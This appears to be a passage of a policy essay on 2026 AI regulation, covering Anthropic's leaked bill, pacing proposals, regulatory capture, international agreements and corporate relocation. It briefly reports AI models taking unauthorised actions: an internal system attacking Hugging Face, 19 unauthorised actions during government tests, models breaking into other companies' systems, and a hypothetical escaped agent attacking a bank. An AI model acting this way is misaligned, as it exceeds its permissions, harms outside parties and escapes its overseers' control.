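Anthropic's leaked bill took the lighter regulatory options. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, which the June framework opposed unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic said the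 wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic published a demanding framework but circulated a softer bill in private, which gives outsiders a reason to judge the company by the bill. A generous reading is that it wanted a bill that could pass.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. The power to block training is the most important change because it could prevent a dangerous model from being built. It would also cover internal systems like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

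Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is roughly right, it supports the employees' argument that one company can't slow frontier AI development much by itself.

### Regulatory capture

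Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators end up serving the companies they are meant to control. Large companies can cause it by asking for rules that only they can afford to follow. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds are a partial defence because they exempt small competitors, but a fast-growing rival would reach them just as it became a serious threat.

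The usual reply, which is partly right, is that governments have to rely on the companies because only the companies know how frontier models work. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet, and an official who has never trained a large model may write a rule that is easy to satisfy but useless.

But the events of 2026 show that companies don't hold all the knowledge that matters. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI understood that its own models were responsible. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Nolan reported. (The institute was running those tests itself, so this also shows that government testers can lose control of a model.)

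Sacks's charge fits the policy he praised at least as well as the one he attacked. A chief executive reportedly drafted the September accord, and only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August scheme, which the public can't read. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. According to The Straits Times, he and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. None of this proves that the companies bought lenient treatment, and the government did restrict OpenAI's product in June, but companies usually spend less on self-regulation than on complying with a law.

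A government can use the companies' knowledge without letting them decide the rules. It can require companies to hand over test results, publish draft rules for others to criticise, and pay its own experts enough to keep them. Anthropic suggests two useful protections for evaluators: paying them from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random. But each company hires its own auditor under the accord.

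Bhatia was right that regulators need regular contact with industry. After May, that contact worked as he hoped in one respect, when Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found in their research. But if he meant that contact could replace rules, he was mistaken. The six companies and the government had plenty of contact by December, and the companies could still leave the accord without paying a fine.

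### What countries agreed with each other

Three efforts in the autumn moved some way towards the shared standards Bhatia favoured, but nobody has yet agreed to a common limit on what AI systems may do.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

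US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. A channel for discussing incidents could still be valuable. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese bank from servers in the United States, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident.

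The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

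Google's absence from the Paris signatories is a little awkward for Bhatia. Google and Meta signed only in Washington, while Microsoft signed only in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies known to have signed both texts. The two texts overlap on outside testing, so it's hard to see a technical reason for signing one and refusing the other.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. Guterres can't require countries to negotiate or sign an agreement. His timetable is also much shorter than the eight years governments took after Chernobyl to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety.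 A year might be enough to agree on a short text about reporting incidents, but probably not on binding limits on training.

### Have companies moved?

No leading AI developer is known to have moved its headquarters or main research to escape AI rules. Most of the American ones have stayed in California, which passed a law on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. OpenAI is opening a laboratory in Singapore under a partnership with the government there. Singapore's guidance for AI agents is voluntary, but nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to escape stricter rules at home.

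Moving often wouldn't free a company from AI rules, because many of them depend on where it sells its product. The EU's AI Act applies to an American developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever its offices are. The developer can avoid the law only by staying out of the European market, so companies withholding products would be better evidence for Bhatia's claim than companies relocating.

Companies had withheld or delayed AI products in Europe before 2026. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new model that handled images as well as text from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025. Meta was mainly concerned with data protection law and Apple with competition law, rather than the AI Act. In 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he took it back within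 days. Europe is a large, rich market, and companies seem more willing to delay a product there than to give up selling it.

The clearest withdrawals of 2026 happened in the United States, which had no compulsory national rules for frontier models. Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos because of the June directive, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6. Neither company moved abroad to avoid the restrictions, and doing so would probably have been difficult because export controls cover technology leaving the country.

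Bhatia's warning may describe governments better than companies. A government that fears losing investment can soften its rules before any company leaves. In the past year, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and New York cut back its AI law until it largely matched California's. Both had other reasons, such as simplifying compliance, so neither case proves that fear of losing companies was decisive. But competition between governments for investment would be hard to detect by counting relocations, and a minimum standard shared by several countries would reduce it.

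### What made governments act

The US government restricted two companies' models, set up a review scheme and got six companies to promise outside audits, although no event in 2026 came near what Russell meant by a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The unnamed chief executive who told Russell that only a disaster would make governments regulate AI was therefore wrong about their willingness to act.

He was more accurate about binding rules. Of the new American measures from this period that are known in any detail, only the June directive forced a frontier developer to change its plans, and it applied to one company and lasted 18 days. The European and state laws on incident reporting do bind developers, but lawmakers wrote them before the Singapore panel. According to Scribner, the United States had no mandatory national framework as of September, although Congress had several bills before it. None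 appears to have become law by early December.

The June order and directive responded to what new models could do, above all in hacking, before any of them had done serious damage. The accord, by contrast, came after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Those incidents were near misses in Russell's terms, and they partly served as a warning shot. The accord's promise about unintended access concerns the same failure.

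Public opinion mattered too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, while communities across the country were fighting new data centres. A short voluntary agreement let the administration respond to voters without slowing an industry it wanted to expand.

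Elections can't fully explain the agreements, because the task force set its deadlines a month after the vote. The companies also had their own reasons to agree. They had seen that officials could withdraw a product without warning, and promising to hire an auditor was a small concession to make that less likely.
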